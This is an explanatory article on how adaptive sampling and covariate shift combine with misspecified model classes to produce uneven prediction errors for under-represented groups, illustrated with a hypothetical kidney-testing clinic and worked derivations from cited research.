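# Adaptive sampling, misspecified models and unfair prediction errors

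## Uneven training data and the people a model serves

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases, called training data, and uses to predict something unknown about new ones. Hospitals use such models to estimate who has a disease, and banks use them to estimate who will repay a loan. The training data seldom represent the people to whom the model will later be applied. Sometimes engineers cause this on purpose by having an algorithm select the cases likely to improve the model most. In other settings, an outcome is recorded only because a doctor ordered a test or a loan officer approved a loan. The model may then predict badly for the kinds of people who hardly appear in the data. More data of the same kind sometimes fixes this, but when the model has the wrong form, the errors may persist for the same people.

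A hypothetical clinic has 10,000 registered adults, 8,000 of them under 60 and 2,000 aged 60 or over. Its doctors want to find early kidney disease, which causes few symptoms but shows up in a laboratory test. The budget covers 1,000 tests. The clinic will fit a model to those results using age and blood pressure, which it has on file for everyone, and then use the model to estimate each patient's risk.

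### Training as a search for the lowest average loss

Each tested patient supplies inputs x (age and blood pressure) and an outcome y, which is 1 if the test finds the disease and 0 if it does not. Researchers also call the outcome a label, and labelling a case means paying to find its outcome. A candidate rule f turns the inputs into a predicted risk f(x), and a loss function measures how far each prediction is from the outcome. Under squared loss, if a patient turns out to be ill, a predicted risk of 70% gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a predicted risk of 20% gives a loss of 0.64.

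The modeller also decides which rules may compete. That set is the model class, F. It might contain every straight-line formula in age and blood pressure, or every setting of the weights in a neural network of a given layout. Training searches F for the rule with the lowest average loss over the n tested patients:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. If the class F does not contain the true relationship between inputs and outcome, it is misspecified, and the procedure returns whichever wrong rule best fits the training data.

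Every tested patient has the same weight in that average. So if four in five tested patients are over 60, patients over 60 account for four fifths of the terms in the sum, whatever their share of the register.

### The patients in the data and the patients on the register

The clinic already knows the results of its 1,000 tested patients, so a low average error on them is of little use in itself. It wants low error on the patients for whom it will use the model. The mix of those patients is the target distribution, here 80% under 60 and 20% older. The training distribution is the mix from which the tested patients came. If the clinic draws its 1,000 names at random, the two are the same, and the average loss of any given rule on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its average loss on the target. The estimate will be too high in some draws and too low in others, but right on average. Nair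 and Foppa (2026) point out in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* that ordinary training assumes this match without stating it.

Now let the doctors reason that kidney disease is commoner in old age, and send 800 of the 1,000 tests to patients over 60. The training distribution becomes 20% younger and 80% older, the reverse of the register. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the mix of inputs ("covariates") differs in this way while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

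$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[y \mid x]$$

For the clinic, this assumption means that among patients of a given age and blood pressure, the same fraction is ill in the tested set as on the register. It holds if the doctors chose whom to test by age and blood pressure alone. It fails if they also considered swollen ankles that nobody wrote down, because the tested 50-year-olds would then be sicker than untested 50-year-olds with identical records.

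The density ratio measures how far the two mixes diverge at a particular input: the frequency of x in the target distribution divided by its frequency in the training distribution. For patients under 60 it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and for older patients 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Under a lottery each tested younger patient would have stood in for 10 people on the register. Now she stands in for 40. Any part of the input space with a ratio above 1 is an under-sampled region. Amortila and colleagues summarise the shift by the largest ratio anywhere,

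$$C_\infty = \sup_x \frac{d_{\text{target}}(x)}{d_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

which can never fall below 1, because the shares in each mix add up to one and the training data cannot be richer than the target everywhere. If the clinic tests nobody under 30, the ratio there has no finite value.

The ratio depends on both mixes, so a dataset is uneven only relative to a particular use. If the clinic lent its model to a nursing home where every resident is over 60, the largest ratio would drop from 4 to 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, even though the 1,000 results are the same. The word "representative" is also ambiguous. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish a sample that mirrors the target population from one that covers the input space. Testing 500 younger and 500 older patients would cover both age groups well, but it would not match the age mix in the register.

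### Random and adaptive sampling

Random sampling gives every patient on the register the same chance of a test. Under adaptive sampling, often called active learning, earlier results help determine who is tested next. The process usually starts with a small set of labelled cases. The computer fits a model to them and scores every unlabelled case by how informative its label would probably be. Someone obtains the label of the top-scoring case, and the computer refits the model and scores the remaining cases again, until the budget is spent. With uncertainty, a common score, the clinic would next test the patient whose predicted risk is closest to 50%.

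A simplified example shows how much well-chosen tests can reveal. Suppose 1,000 patients are lined up by blood pressure, and everybody above some unknown cut-off is ill and nobody below it is. Testing the patient in the middle rules out half of the line. Ten tests, each in the middle of the remaining range, find the cut-off exactly, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 exceeds the 1,001 places where it could lie. Ten tests on randomly chosen patients would leave, on average, a stretch of roughly 170 patients that might contain it. But this method works only if there is a single cut-off. If very low blood pressure also went with the disease, the ten tests could easily miss every patient with that pattern.

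Measured gains are less dramatic. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies, mostly about training models to recognise animals in sound recordings and camera-trap photographs. Seven of the studies that included random sampling as a comparison reported the share of labels saved, with a mean of 64% and a maximum of 89%. That is a small sample, and a collection full of near-duplicate photographs can make any selection rule look efficient. McEwen and colleagues also found studies in which adaptive selection performed the same as random selection or worse.

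The case for adaptive sampling also rests on labels being expensive, which is no longer true in some fields. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers about 8 cents a label to mark hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, while the language model GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent a label. Classifiers trained on some 25,000 machine labels outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, and none of the four adaptive rules reliably beat random sampling. Language-technology researchers who answered the survey in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) still expect active learning to stay relevant, but uncertain savings remain one of the main obstacles, as in a survey more than 15 years earlier.

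However, a language model can't supply many kinds of labels, such as the result of a kidney test. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of rare medical conditions, where cases are scarce. Adaptive methods are also used in drug discovery, clinical trials, chemistry and psychology, where each observation can require a synthesis, a patient or an hour of a volunteer's time.

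### How training data become uneven

Adaptive sampling skews the training data by design. In the halving example, most tests fall near the cut-off, and almost none come from the healthiest and sickest patients. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) describe the general pattern in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. The sampling rule selects informative inputs, but the trained model is then used on inputs as they naturally occur, which results in covariate shift.

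The same happens when the aim of selection is to find cases rather than train a model. In the summer of 2020, Greece used an adaptive system called Eva at all 40 of its points of entry to decide which travellers to test for COVID-19. Eva grouped travellers by country, region, age and gender, used recent results to estimate how common infection was in each group, and allocated tests accordingly. About 17% of arriving households got a test in peak season. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues estimate in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that Eva caught 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have caught. They estimate that the factor fell to 1.36 in October, when there were fewer arrivals and tests were less scarce. The designers reserved some tests for groups they knew little about. If every test had gone to the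 groups with the highest current estimates, Greece would have had no fresh data on many of the others within days and could have missed a sudden jump in prevalence.

Much of the unevenness in training data arises without any algorithm, because people collect what is easy to collect. A clinic that tests whoever turns up on weekday mornings will see few patients with day jobs. Nair and Foppa report that databases of materials lean toward well-known compounds and materials already in existing repositories. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) reports that ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that much of computer vision has trained on, drew about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did markedly worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the photographs came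 from Pakistan or India. Samples also become less representative as populations change, so one that represented Boston thirty years ago does not represent it today.

In other datasets, an outcome is recorded only if someone first decided to measure it, a problem known as selective labels. If the clinic skips the new tests and trains on its old records, it has kidney results only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Leaving out the untested patients gives a skewed sample. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how many medical researchers instead label untested patients as healthy, which puts errors into the labels. If 5% of 7,800 untested patients under 60 were ill, the clinic would record 390 sick people as healthy. Covariate shift would no longer describe the data, because the recorded rate of illness at a given age and blood pressure would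 be lower than the true rate. If doctors also test one group less readily than another at equal risk, the false "healthy" labels will be more common in that group.

### What an average hides

Suppose that the clinic's rule, fitted to the 800 older and 200 younger patients, misclassifies 5% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the error on the population as a weighted sum of the errors on its groups:

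$$R = \sum_g \gamma_g R_g$$

Here R_g is the error on group g and γ_g is its prevalence, the share of the target population that belongs to it. The rule's error on the clinic's register is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If the clinic checks the rule on more patients chosen in the same uneven way, the weights are the groups' shares of the data, which Rolf and colleagues call allocations, and the measured error is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. The rule and its group errors are the same in both sums, but the different weights would lead the clinic to put the error on its register at less than half its true value.

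Even with correct weights, a model can predict much worse for a small group than for everyone else. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. A model that errs on 4% of the others and on 24% of pregnant patients has an overall error of only 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%. Training can also widen such a gap. A change to the model that lowers the error by 0.3 percentage points on the large group and raises it by 5 points on the small one lowers the average error, because 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 is more than 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A procedure that minimises average error will therefore make the change. Whether the resulting gap is unfair depends on the fairness criterion.

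None of this requires the small group to be under-sampled, and an under-sampled region is not the same thing as a protected group. An under-sampled region is a set of input values. A protected group is a set of people whom law or ethics singles out, for instance by sex, ethnicity or age. At the clinic the under-sampled region is everyone under 60, so region and group coincide when the question is fairness between age groups. If men and women have the same age profile, however, the shortage of young patients affects both sexes equally. Partial overlap is probably the most common case. Suppose an immigrant community has 1,000 people on the register, 900 of them under 60. The clinic tests 2.5% of its younger patients and 40% of its older ones, so about 62 of its 1,000 tests go to this community, which makes up 10% of the register and 6% of the data. The community's density ratio is about 1.6,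 even though the doctors did not select patients by origin.

A group can also be rare in the data because it is rare in the population. HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images, contains about 20 images of lighter skin for each image of darker skin. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) compares this with a reported ratio of 22 to 1 in the source population. Darker skin makes up about 4.8% of the data and 4.3% of the population, so its density ratio (population share divided by data share) is roughly 0.9, and it is if anything slightly over-sampled. A model may still do badly on darker skin because it has seen few examples. If the model is used in a hospital where half of the patients have darker skin, the density ratio rises above 10.

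A region can have many cases and still be under-sampled. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) cites rules of thumb of around 30 cases, or 20 to 50, for each minority subgroup. The clinic's 200 younger patients far exceed these numbers but are still under-sampled by a factor of four.

The right remedy for unfair prediction errors depends on their cause. Suresh and Guttag describe a medical researcher whose heart-attack model missed more cases among women than among men. She had too few records of women with heart attacks, so she gathered more, and the model improved. Her colleague found that his model for rating job applicants marked women down, so he also added many more women to his data. His model did not improve, because its labels were human assessors' ratings, and the new ratings reflected the same prejudice as the old ones.

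## Why a misspecified model fails where data are rare

More data can fail to help even when every label is correct. If the model class contains no rule of the right shape, training returns a compromise that depends on the proportion of each kind of case in the data. Predictions for people of a kind that is rare in the data can be very wrong, and a larger dataset with the same mix does not reduce those errors.

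### The best rule in a wrong class

Let f*(x) be the true average outcome among people with inputs x. At the clinic, this is the share of patients of a given age and blood pressure who have kidney disease. A misspecified class F does not contain f*, so a model from it never reaches the truth, even with infinite training data, as *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) explains. The paper's example is a regression that assumes the wrong noise distribution, so a class can be misspecified even if it gets every average right. Under squared loss, though, only errors in the average make predictions worse.

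Even a misspecified class has a best member. The best-in-class predictor is the member with the lowest error on the target distribution:

$$f_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[(f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big]$$

No member of the class can have a lower error than this predictor, however much data it is trained on. Sloman and colleagues measure how misspecified a class is by the gap between this predictor and the truth, averaged over the target distribution. They doubt that the gap is often zero, since modellers rarely know the exact form of the process that generates the outcomes and often simplify it on purpose. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, quote the statistician David Cox to the same effect: "The very word model implies simplification and idealization."

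Training minimises the error on the training distribution, so with unlimited data it returns the member of F closest to f* on that distribution. If F contains f*, this member is also the best-in-class predictor, because f* has the lowest possible error under any mix of inputs. If F does not contain f*, the two can differ greatly. Buja and colleagues show that in straight-line regression, the slopes of the best line depend on where the inputs fall. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines a model as misspecified when the quantity it estimates changes with the distribution of the inputs.

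Based on that definition, a modeller can roughly check for misspecification by refitting the model without part of the over-represented group. If the fitted relationship changes by much more than chance would explain, the model class is probably misspecified. The check provides no information about regions with no data.

### Two groups and one straight line

Suppose that groups A and B each make up half of the target distribution. Everyone in A has x = 1 and everyone in B has x = 3. The true relationship is y = x², so the outcome is 1 for A and 9 for B, and for now there is no noise. The modeller fits a line through the origin, y = bx, and so has only the slope b to choose. If a share p of the training cases comes from B, the average loss is

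$$(1-p)(1-b)^2 + p\,(9-3b)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the slope that training returns:

$$b = \frac{1+26p}{1+8p}$$

The fitted b is 14/5 = 2.8 when B makes up half of the data and 1.52/1.16 ≈ 1.31 when B makes up 2%. The table compares the squared errors of these fits with those of a fit from a class that has the right shape, y = bx².

| Model class | B's share of the data | Fitted b | Error on A | Error on B | Average on the target | Average on the training mix |
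|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = bx | 50% | 2.80 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| y = bx | 2% | 1.31 | 0.10 | 25.7 | 12.9 | 0.61 |
| y = bx² | either | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When B is rare, its predicted outcome is 3.9 instead of 9. The slope depends only on B's share, so a thousand cases with 20 from B and a million cases with 20,000 from B give the same line. The 20,000 B cases would be plenty to estimate B's outcome separately, but the A cases still outnumber them 49 to 1.

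The last column shows the error a modeller would measure on fresh cases with the same 2% share, and it is as misleading as the clinic's check on unevenly chosen patients. On the target distribution, the skewed fit's error is seven times that of the line fitted to balanced data, but in this column it is about a third as large (0.61 against 1.80).

Balanced data do not make the line fair either. When each group makes up half the data, the error on A is nine times the error on B. This is because a change in slope moves the prediction at x = 3 three times as far as the prediction at x = 1, so each B case has more influence on the slope than each A case. The two errors are equal when B makes up a quarter of the data. The slope is then 2.5 and both errors are 2.25. No slope brings both errors below 2.25, so reducing both would require a different model class.

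The same model can look right to someone who works only with group A. If the inputs in A ranged from 0.9 to 1.1 instead of all being 1, the line y = x would be off by at most 0.11 there. Sloman and colleagues illustrate this with data from y = x² plus noise, sampled from only part of the range of x. A model of the form y = βx² fitted to these data still predicts well over the rest of the range, but one of the form y = βx predicts much worse there than it does after training on the full range.

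Buja and colleagues emphasise that when cases are drawn at random, a wrong model produces unstable estimates even if the outcomes contain no noise. If each of 1,000 cases has a 2% chance of coming from B, the number of B cases will usually lie between 11 and 29. The slope then ranges from about 1.18 to 1.42, and the error on B from about 30 down to 22. The correct model, y = bx², gives b = 1 exactly in every sample.

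### Too little data, noise and biased labels

A group can also have a high error for reasons that have nothing to do with the shape of the model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error on a group g into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs. Bias is the gap between that best prediction and the method's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is the further error from having only one finite training set, which might have turned out differently. Misspecification adds to the bias, and a shortage of data adds to the variance.

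Suppose the outcomes in the example also have noise with a variance of 1, and exactly 20 of 1,000 cases come from B. For the line y = bx, the error on B consists of 1 from noise, 25.7 from bias and about 0.008 from variance. For y = bx², it consists of 1 from noise, nothing from bias and about 0.03 from variance. If the sample shrinks to 50 cases with one from B, the variance of y = bx² rises to 0.62. More data would reduce that variance, but would remove almost none of the line's error. The line is the wrong model but has the lower variance, so a modeller who looked only at the stability of the estimates would choose it.

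The main source of error depends on the sample. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) reports simulations with misspecified models in which ordinary least squares remained competitive when samples were small and the inputs explained little of the outcome. Correcting for covariate shift helped more as the noise fell and the bias from the shift grew. So misspecification is mainly a problem in large datasets with little noise, where the other sources of error are small.

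Chen and colleagues tried to measure the parts on real data. One task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, from 32,561 census records. Their model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, the gap between the sexes in missed high earners shrank by 40%. They then fitted a curve to the errors at different sample sizes n:

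$$\text{error}_g(n) = \alpha_g n^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g$$

The first term vanishes as n grows, and δ is the error that would be left with unlimited data of the same kind. They estimated that gaps of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and about 8 points in people wrongly predicted to be high earners would remain. A good part of the unfairness therefore came from too little data, but some of it did not. The rest could come from misspecification, noise or both, because δ contains both bias and noise. Separating the two requires an estimate of the noise, which is hard to get when there are many inputs. Their estimates suggest that noise alone differs considerably between men and women in these data.

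Rarity does not always drive the error. In a second task, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups, lower than White patients, who made up 71%.

This decomposition does not include label bias, which Chen and colleagues set aside as outside the scope of their work. To add it to the example, suppose that a faulty instrument records 6 for members of B whose true outcome is 9. The class y = bx² contains the true function, and the data are balanced. Training gives b = 55/82 ≈ 0.67, so the model predicts about 6.04 for B. The squared error is 0.001 against the recorded outcomes but 8.8 against the true ones. A richer model, or one trained on more data, would fit the wrong numbers even more closely. A test on a separate, perfectly balanced sample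 would reveal misspecification, but it would miss label bias if the same instrument supplied the labels.

### How much a skewed mix can amplify the error

Every line in the two-group example is badly wrong for somebody. One might hope that the trouble disappears if the class contains a rule that is nearly right for everyone. Amortila and colleagues prove that it doesn't. They assume that some member of the class, f̄, is never further than ε from the truth at any input:

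$$\sup_x |\bar f(x)-f^*(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

The squared error of f̄ is then at most ε² on any mix of people. Let C be the largest density ratio between the target and the training distribution, written C_∞ earlier, and let f̂ be the rule that ordinary least squares returns given unlimited data. Writing R for the average squared distance from the truth, the target error of f̂ has an upper bound:

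$$R_{\text{target}}(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{d_{\text{target}}(x)}{d_{\text{train}}(x)}\big(\hat f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2\right] \le C\,R_{\text{train}}(\hat f) \le C\,R_{\text{train}}(\bar f) \le C\varepsilon^2$$

The equality rewrites an average over the target as a weighted average over the training distribution, in which no weight exceeds C. The middle inequality holds because training chose f̂ over f̄, so f̂ cannot have the higher training error. With a finite number of cases n and a finite class, there is a further term proportional to C log|F| / n, where |F| is the number of rules in the class. The shift therefore divides the sample size by C in this term, so that at C = 25 the term is as large with 10,000 cases as it would be with 400 cases and no shift. The term shrinks as n grows, but Cε² does not.

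Amortila and colleagues call this growth of the error, from ε² to as much as Cε², "misspecification amplification". An upper bound does not prove that it happens, so they also construct a case with only two rules in which it does.

In the construction, x is a number between 0 and 1 and the outcome is a fair coin toss, so the true average is f*(x) = 0.5 everywhere. The training inputs are spread evenly over this range, while the target inputs all lie in the strip from 0 to 1/C, where the density ratio is exactly C. The rule f̄ predicts 0.5 + ε everywhere. The rule f_bad predicts exactly 0.5 outside the strip and 0.5 + ζ inside it. On the training distribution, the squared error is ε² for f̄ and ζ²/C for f_bad, since f_bad errs on only a fraction 1/C of the inputs. Training therefore picks f_bad whenever ζ is smaller than √C·ε.

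Take ε = 0.1 and C = 25. The strip runs from 0 to 0.04, and f̄ predicts 0.6 everywhere. With ζ = 0.49, f_bad predicts 0.99 inside the strip, where the truth is 0.5. Its training error is 0.49²/25 = 0.0096, just below the 0.01 of f̄, so training selects it. Its target error is 0.49² ≈ 0.24, against 0.01 for the rule that training rejected. As ζ approaches 0.5, the target error approaches Cε² = 0.25, the full factor of 25. (The construction requires √C·ε to be at most 0.5, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1.)

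Averaging the two rules doesn't solve the problem. Amortila and colleagues calculate that when ζ is set to √C·ε, the best mixture of the two on the training distribution is half of each. Its target error is (√C + 1)²ε²/4, which is 0.09 with these numbers, nine times the error of f̄. Minimizing the maximum error instead of the average error works in this construction but can fail when outcomes are noisy. If an outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, a prediction of 0.25 is right on average but misses by 0.75 whenever the outcome is 1. A prediction of 0.5 never misses by more than 0.5, so minimizing the maximum error selects 0.5 over the correct 0.25. Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which avoids the factor C.

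The construction shows that prediction errors can be unfair even without adaptive sampling or any other source of skew. Suppose that the people in the strip are a minority group and that the modeller draws a random sample, in which 4% of the cases come from the group, as in the population. For the population as a whole, f_bad is the better rule, with an error of 0.0096 against 0.01. But the group's error is an average over the strip alone, where the density ratio between group and data is 1/0.04 = 25. The group's error is therefore 0.24, even though the sample is representative. Under-sampling the group would make the ratio larger.

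The factor C is a worst case, and ordinary problems may stay well below it. In the two-group example, the line with slope 2.5 is never off by more than 1.5, so ε² = 2.25. B's density ratio is 0.5/0.02 = 25, which puts the upper bound on the target error at 56. The actual error is 12.9. Amortila and colleagues leave for future work how common and how harmful amplification is in practice. They do show that the assumption about f̄ is strong. If the class is close to the truth only on average over the training distribution, it might contain nothing but f_bad, and then every method that has to return a member of the class suffers the full amplification.

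### When the class contains the truth

If ε = 0, the term Cε² disappears and only the error from finite data is left. The skew still matters, but more data of the same kind now repair it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, give a sharper result for models with a fixed number of parameters. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters under which the observed outcomes are most probable. With normally distributed noise of constant variance, it is the same as least squares. They prove that if the class contains the truth and the sample is large enough, the target error of maximum likelihood falls, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, as

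$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_{\text{target}}\,I_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

Here I is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely cases from a given distribution determine the parameters, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They also prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

With a single parameter, the expression is a ratio of two averages. In the class y = bx² with noise variance 1, the information in a case is x⁴, which is 1 for A and 81 for B. Its average is 41 over the target distribution and, with B at 2% of the data, 0.98 + 0.02 × 81 = 2.6 over the training distribution. The ratio is 41/2.6 ≈ 15.8, so the skewed sample must be about 16 times as large as a balanced one to reach the same target error. That error is 0.016 with 1,000 skewed cases and 0.00016 with 100,000.

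The result holds even if the density ratio is infinite. If the modeller collects data only on A, the density ratio for B is infinite, but the information ratio is 41/1 = 41. With 1,000 cases from A, the average target error is 0.041, although the modeller has never observed a member of B. This low error depends entirely on the model class, which assumes that the relationship at x = 1 continues in the same form to x = 3. The data from A could not reveal that this assumption was false.

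Ge and colleagues work through a similar case with d inputs. The training inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the target inputs have the same spread but a mean that lies a distance a away. The target error then grows with a² + d. With 10 inputs and a shift of 5, a² + d is 35, compared with 10 without the shift, so the modeller needs 3.5 times as many cases, even though the largest density ratio is infinite. The guarantee holds only above a minimum sample size, which here is a constant multiple of about 700 cases and rises as the shift grows.

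Once the class is misspecified, the guarantee fails. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified cases maximum likelihood never converges to the best-in-class predictor, while a reweighted version does. The line y = bx is one such case, with a fitted slope that stays near 1.31 when the best-in-class slope is 2.8. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces this distinction to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. He showed in 2000 that, for models with a fixed number of parameters, the mix of inputs matters when the model is wrong, and ordinary maximum likelihood suffices when it is right. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) reports a small simulation consistent with this, in which training and test inputs came from different normal distributions.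 With polynomials of degree 3, a class that contained the truth, an ordinary fit did as well as one that corrected for the shift. The paper's theory predicts that the correction helps with polynomials of degree 2, which did not contain the truth.

### Are large neural networks misspecified?

A straight line can represent few relationships, but Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are so expressive that almost any true relationship nearly falls within their model class. The well-specified case would then be the relevant one in practice. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly recommends that modellers allow any solution that might describe the data, with a mild preference for some solutions, instead of restricting the class to a few plausible shapes.

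This objection is partly right. Gogolashvili and colleagues review experiments and theory suggesting that models with very many parameters are more robust to covariate shift than small ones, and their own analysis explains why. They study kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple linear models and highly flexible ones, depending on the choice of a function called the kernel. They show that the ordinary fit converges to the member of the class closest to the truth on the training distribution. However much data it has, its target error includes the distance between that member and the one closest to the truth on the target distribution. This distance is zero if the class contains the truth or can approximate any function arbitrarily closely. Adding parameters brings a class nearer to the second condition.

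However, a flexible class can still be misspecified. Gogolashvili and colleagues give the example of smooth functions used to fit a relationship that has a jump. Suppose that prescriptions become free at 60 and the share of patients who collect their medicine jumps at that age. A smooth curve has to start rising before 60 or finish rising after it, and the age mix of the data determines which side of 60 the errors fall on. Many models in use are also small. The model that Chen and colleagues trained for intensive care was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, much as the line does.

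Regularisation can cause the same problem even when the model class contains the truth. Modellers usually add a penalty to the loss so that training favours simpler rules. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, argues that such soft constraints affect what large networks learn more than the hard limits of the class do. In the two-group example, let the class be y = ax + cx², which contains the truth at a = 0 and c = 1, and let training minimise the average loss plus λc², a penalty on curvature. With λ = 1 and balanced data, the squared errors are 0.41 for A and 0.05 for B. With B at 2% of the data, they are 0.04 for A and 9.9 for B. Fitting B's few cases would reduce the average loss too little to offset the penalty on the curvature they need.

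The remedy is simpler than for the straight line. Lowering λ to 0.01 reduces the error on B in the skewed data to 0.007. With noisy outcomes, a weaker penalty increases variance, so it works only if the modeller has enough cases. More data of the same kind therefore help here, provided that she relaxes the penalty as they come in. If she keeps λ fixed, or tunes it to minimise average error on a test set with the same 2% share, B may benefit little.

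Experiments with deep networks fit this account. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton, who gave some classes of training cases more weight in the loss. The extra weight affected the network's predictions early in training but stopped mattering once the network separated the positive from the negative cases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project on the photograph collection CIFAR-10, reports the same pattern and adds that a penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect. A network that already fits every training case has almost no loss left to trade between groups, so the mix of cases matters much less than it does for a line. But a perfect fit to 20 cases from B is weak evidence about the next case from B, so the group then suffers from too little data rather than from misspecification.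 The project also included three tests of covariate shift, in which reweighting made little difference. The paper suggests that the test data may have been unsuitable, so these results are weak evidence either way.

Extra model capacity doesn't help if a relevant input is missing. Suppose that among patients with a certain age and blood pressure, 10% of group A and 30% of group B have kidney disease, and the difference is due to diet, which nobody recorded. If group membership is also unrecorded, any model must predict the same risk for all these patients. When B supplies 2% of the cases with these inputs, the best fit is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 10.4%, which is almost right for A and about 20 points too low for B. The model class need not be misspecified, since 10.4% is the correct average for the people in the data. The assumption that fails is covariate shift. If half of the target patients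 with these inputs come from B, their average risk is 20%, so the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome has changed along with the mix of groups.

Chen and colleagues found a pattern in the census data that might have such a cause. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, their model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men, a much smaller gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain more of the variation in pay for male managers than for female ones. If so, the remedy would be to record more about managers' jobs, for instance by dividing the category more finely.

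Sometimes the data record the group, but the modeller leaves it out because the law forbids its use or because she wants to apply the same rule to everyone. The arithmetic is the same as for a missing input, so the pooled rule follows the larger group wherever the two groups' relations differ. Fitting a separate model for each group removes this compromise but leaves each model with fewer cases to learn from. When Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the error rates rose for both groups.

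## When the model chooses its own training data

The two-group example took B's 2% share of the data as given. Under adaptive sampling, the mix depends on the model, because the computer uses the model to score the unlabelled cases and choose which to label, then fits the model to the new labels. A model of the wrong form can therefore send tests to the wrong people, and its fit is then a compromise based on the skewed results. David MacKay raised the problem in 1992 in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. His scores for the value of a new measurement all assume that the model class is correct, and he suggested that this might be their main weakness.

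### Two ways to score a case

Uncertainty sampling requests the label about which the model is least sure. *D-CALM* (2023), a paper on reducing bias in active learning, lists three common versions. Let P(y | x) be the predicted probability of outcome y for a case with inputs x, and let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the most and second most probable outcomes. The three rules select:

$$\text{least confident: } \arg\max_x\; 1-P(\hat y_1\mid x)$$

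$$\text{smallest margin: } \arg\min_x\; P(\hat y_1\mid x)-P(\hat y_2\mid x)$$

$$\text{highest entropy: } \arg\max_x\; -\sum_y P(y\mid x)\log P(y\mid x)$$

If there are only two outcomes, all three rules select the case whose predicted risk is closest to 50%. With more outcomes, they can disagree. Suppose two patients each have one of three conditions, with predicted probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% for the first patient and 40%, 30% and 30% for the second. The margin rule selects the first patient, whose top two conditions are only 5 percentage points apart. The other two rules select the second, whose entropy is higher (1.57 bits against 1.23).

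A predicted risk of 50% can arise in two ways. The parameters may be well known and the outcome a coin toss, and then another label is of no use. Or half of the plausible parameter values may imply a risk near 0 and the other half a risk near 100%, and then one label rules out half of them. Uncertainty sampling treats these cases alike. Expected information gain separates them. Sloman and colleagues call it the dominant criterion for adaptive experiments in many fields, particularly in the behavioural sciences. Writing p(θ) for the current probability of the parameter values θ, it is

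$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x,y)}{p(\theta)}\right]=H(y\mid x)-H(y\mid x,\theta)$$

Here H is entropy, so the gain is the current uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. For the coin toss, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the case where different parameter values give different predictions, it is close to 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

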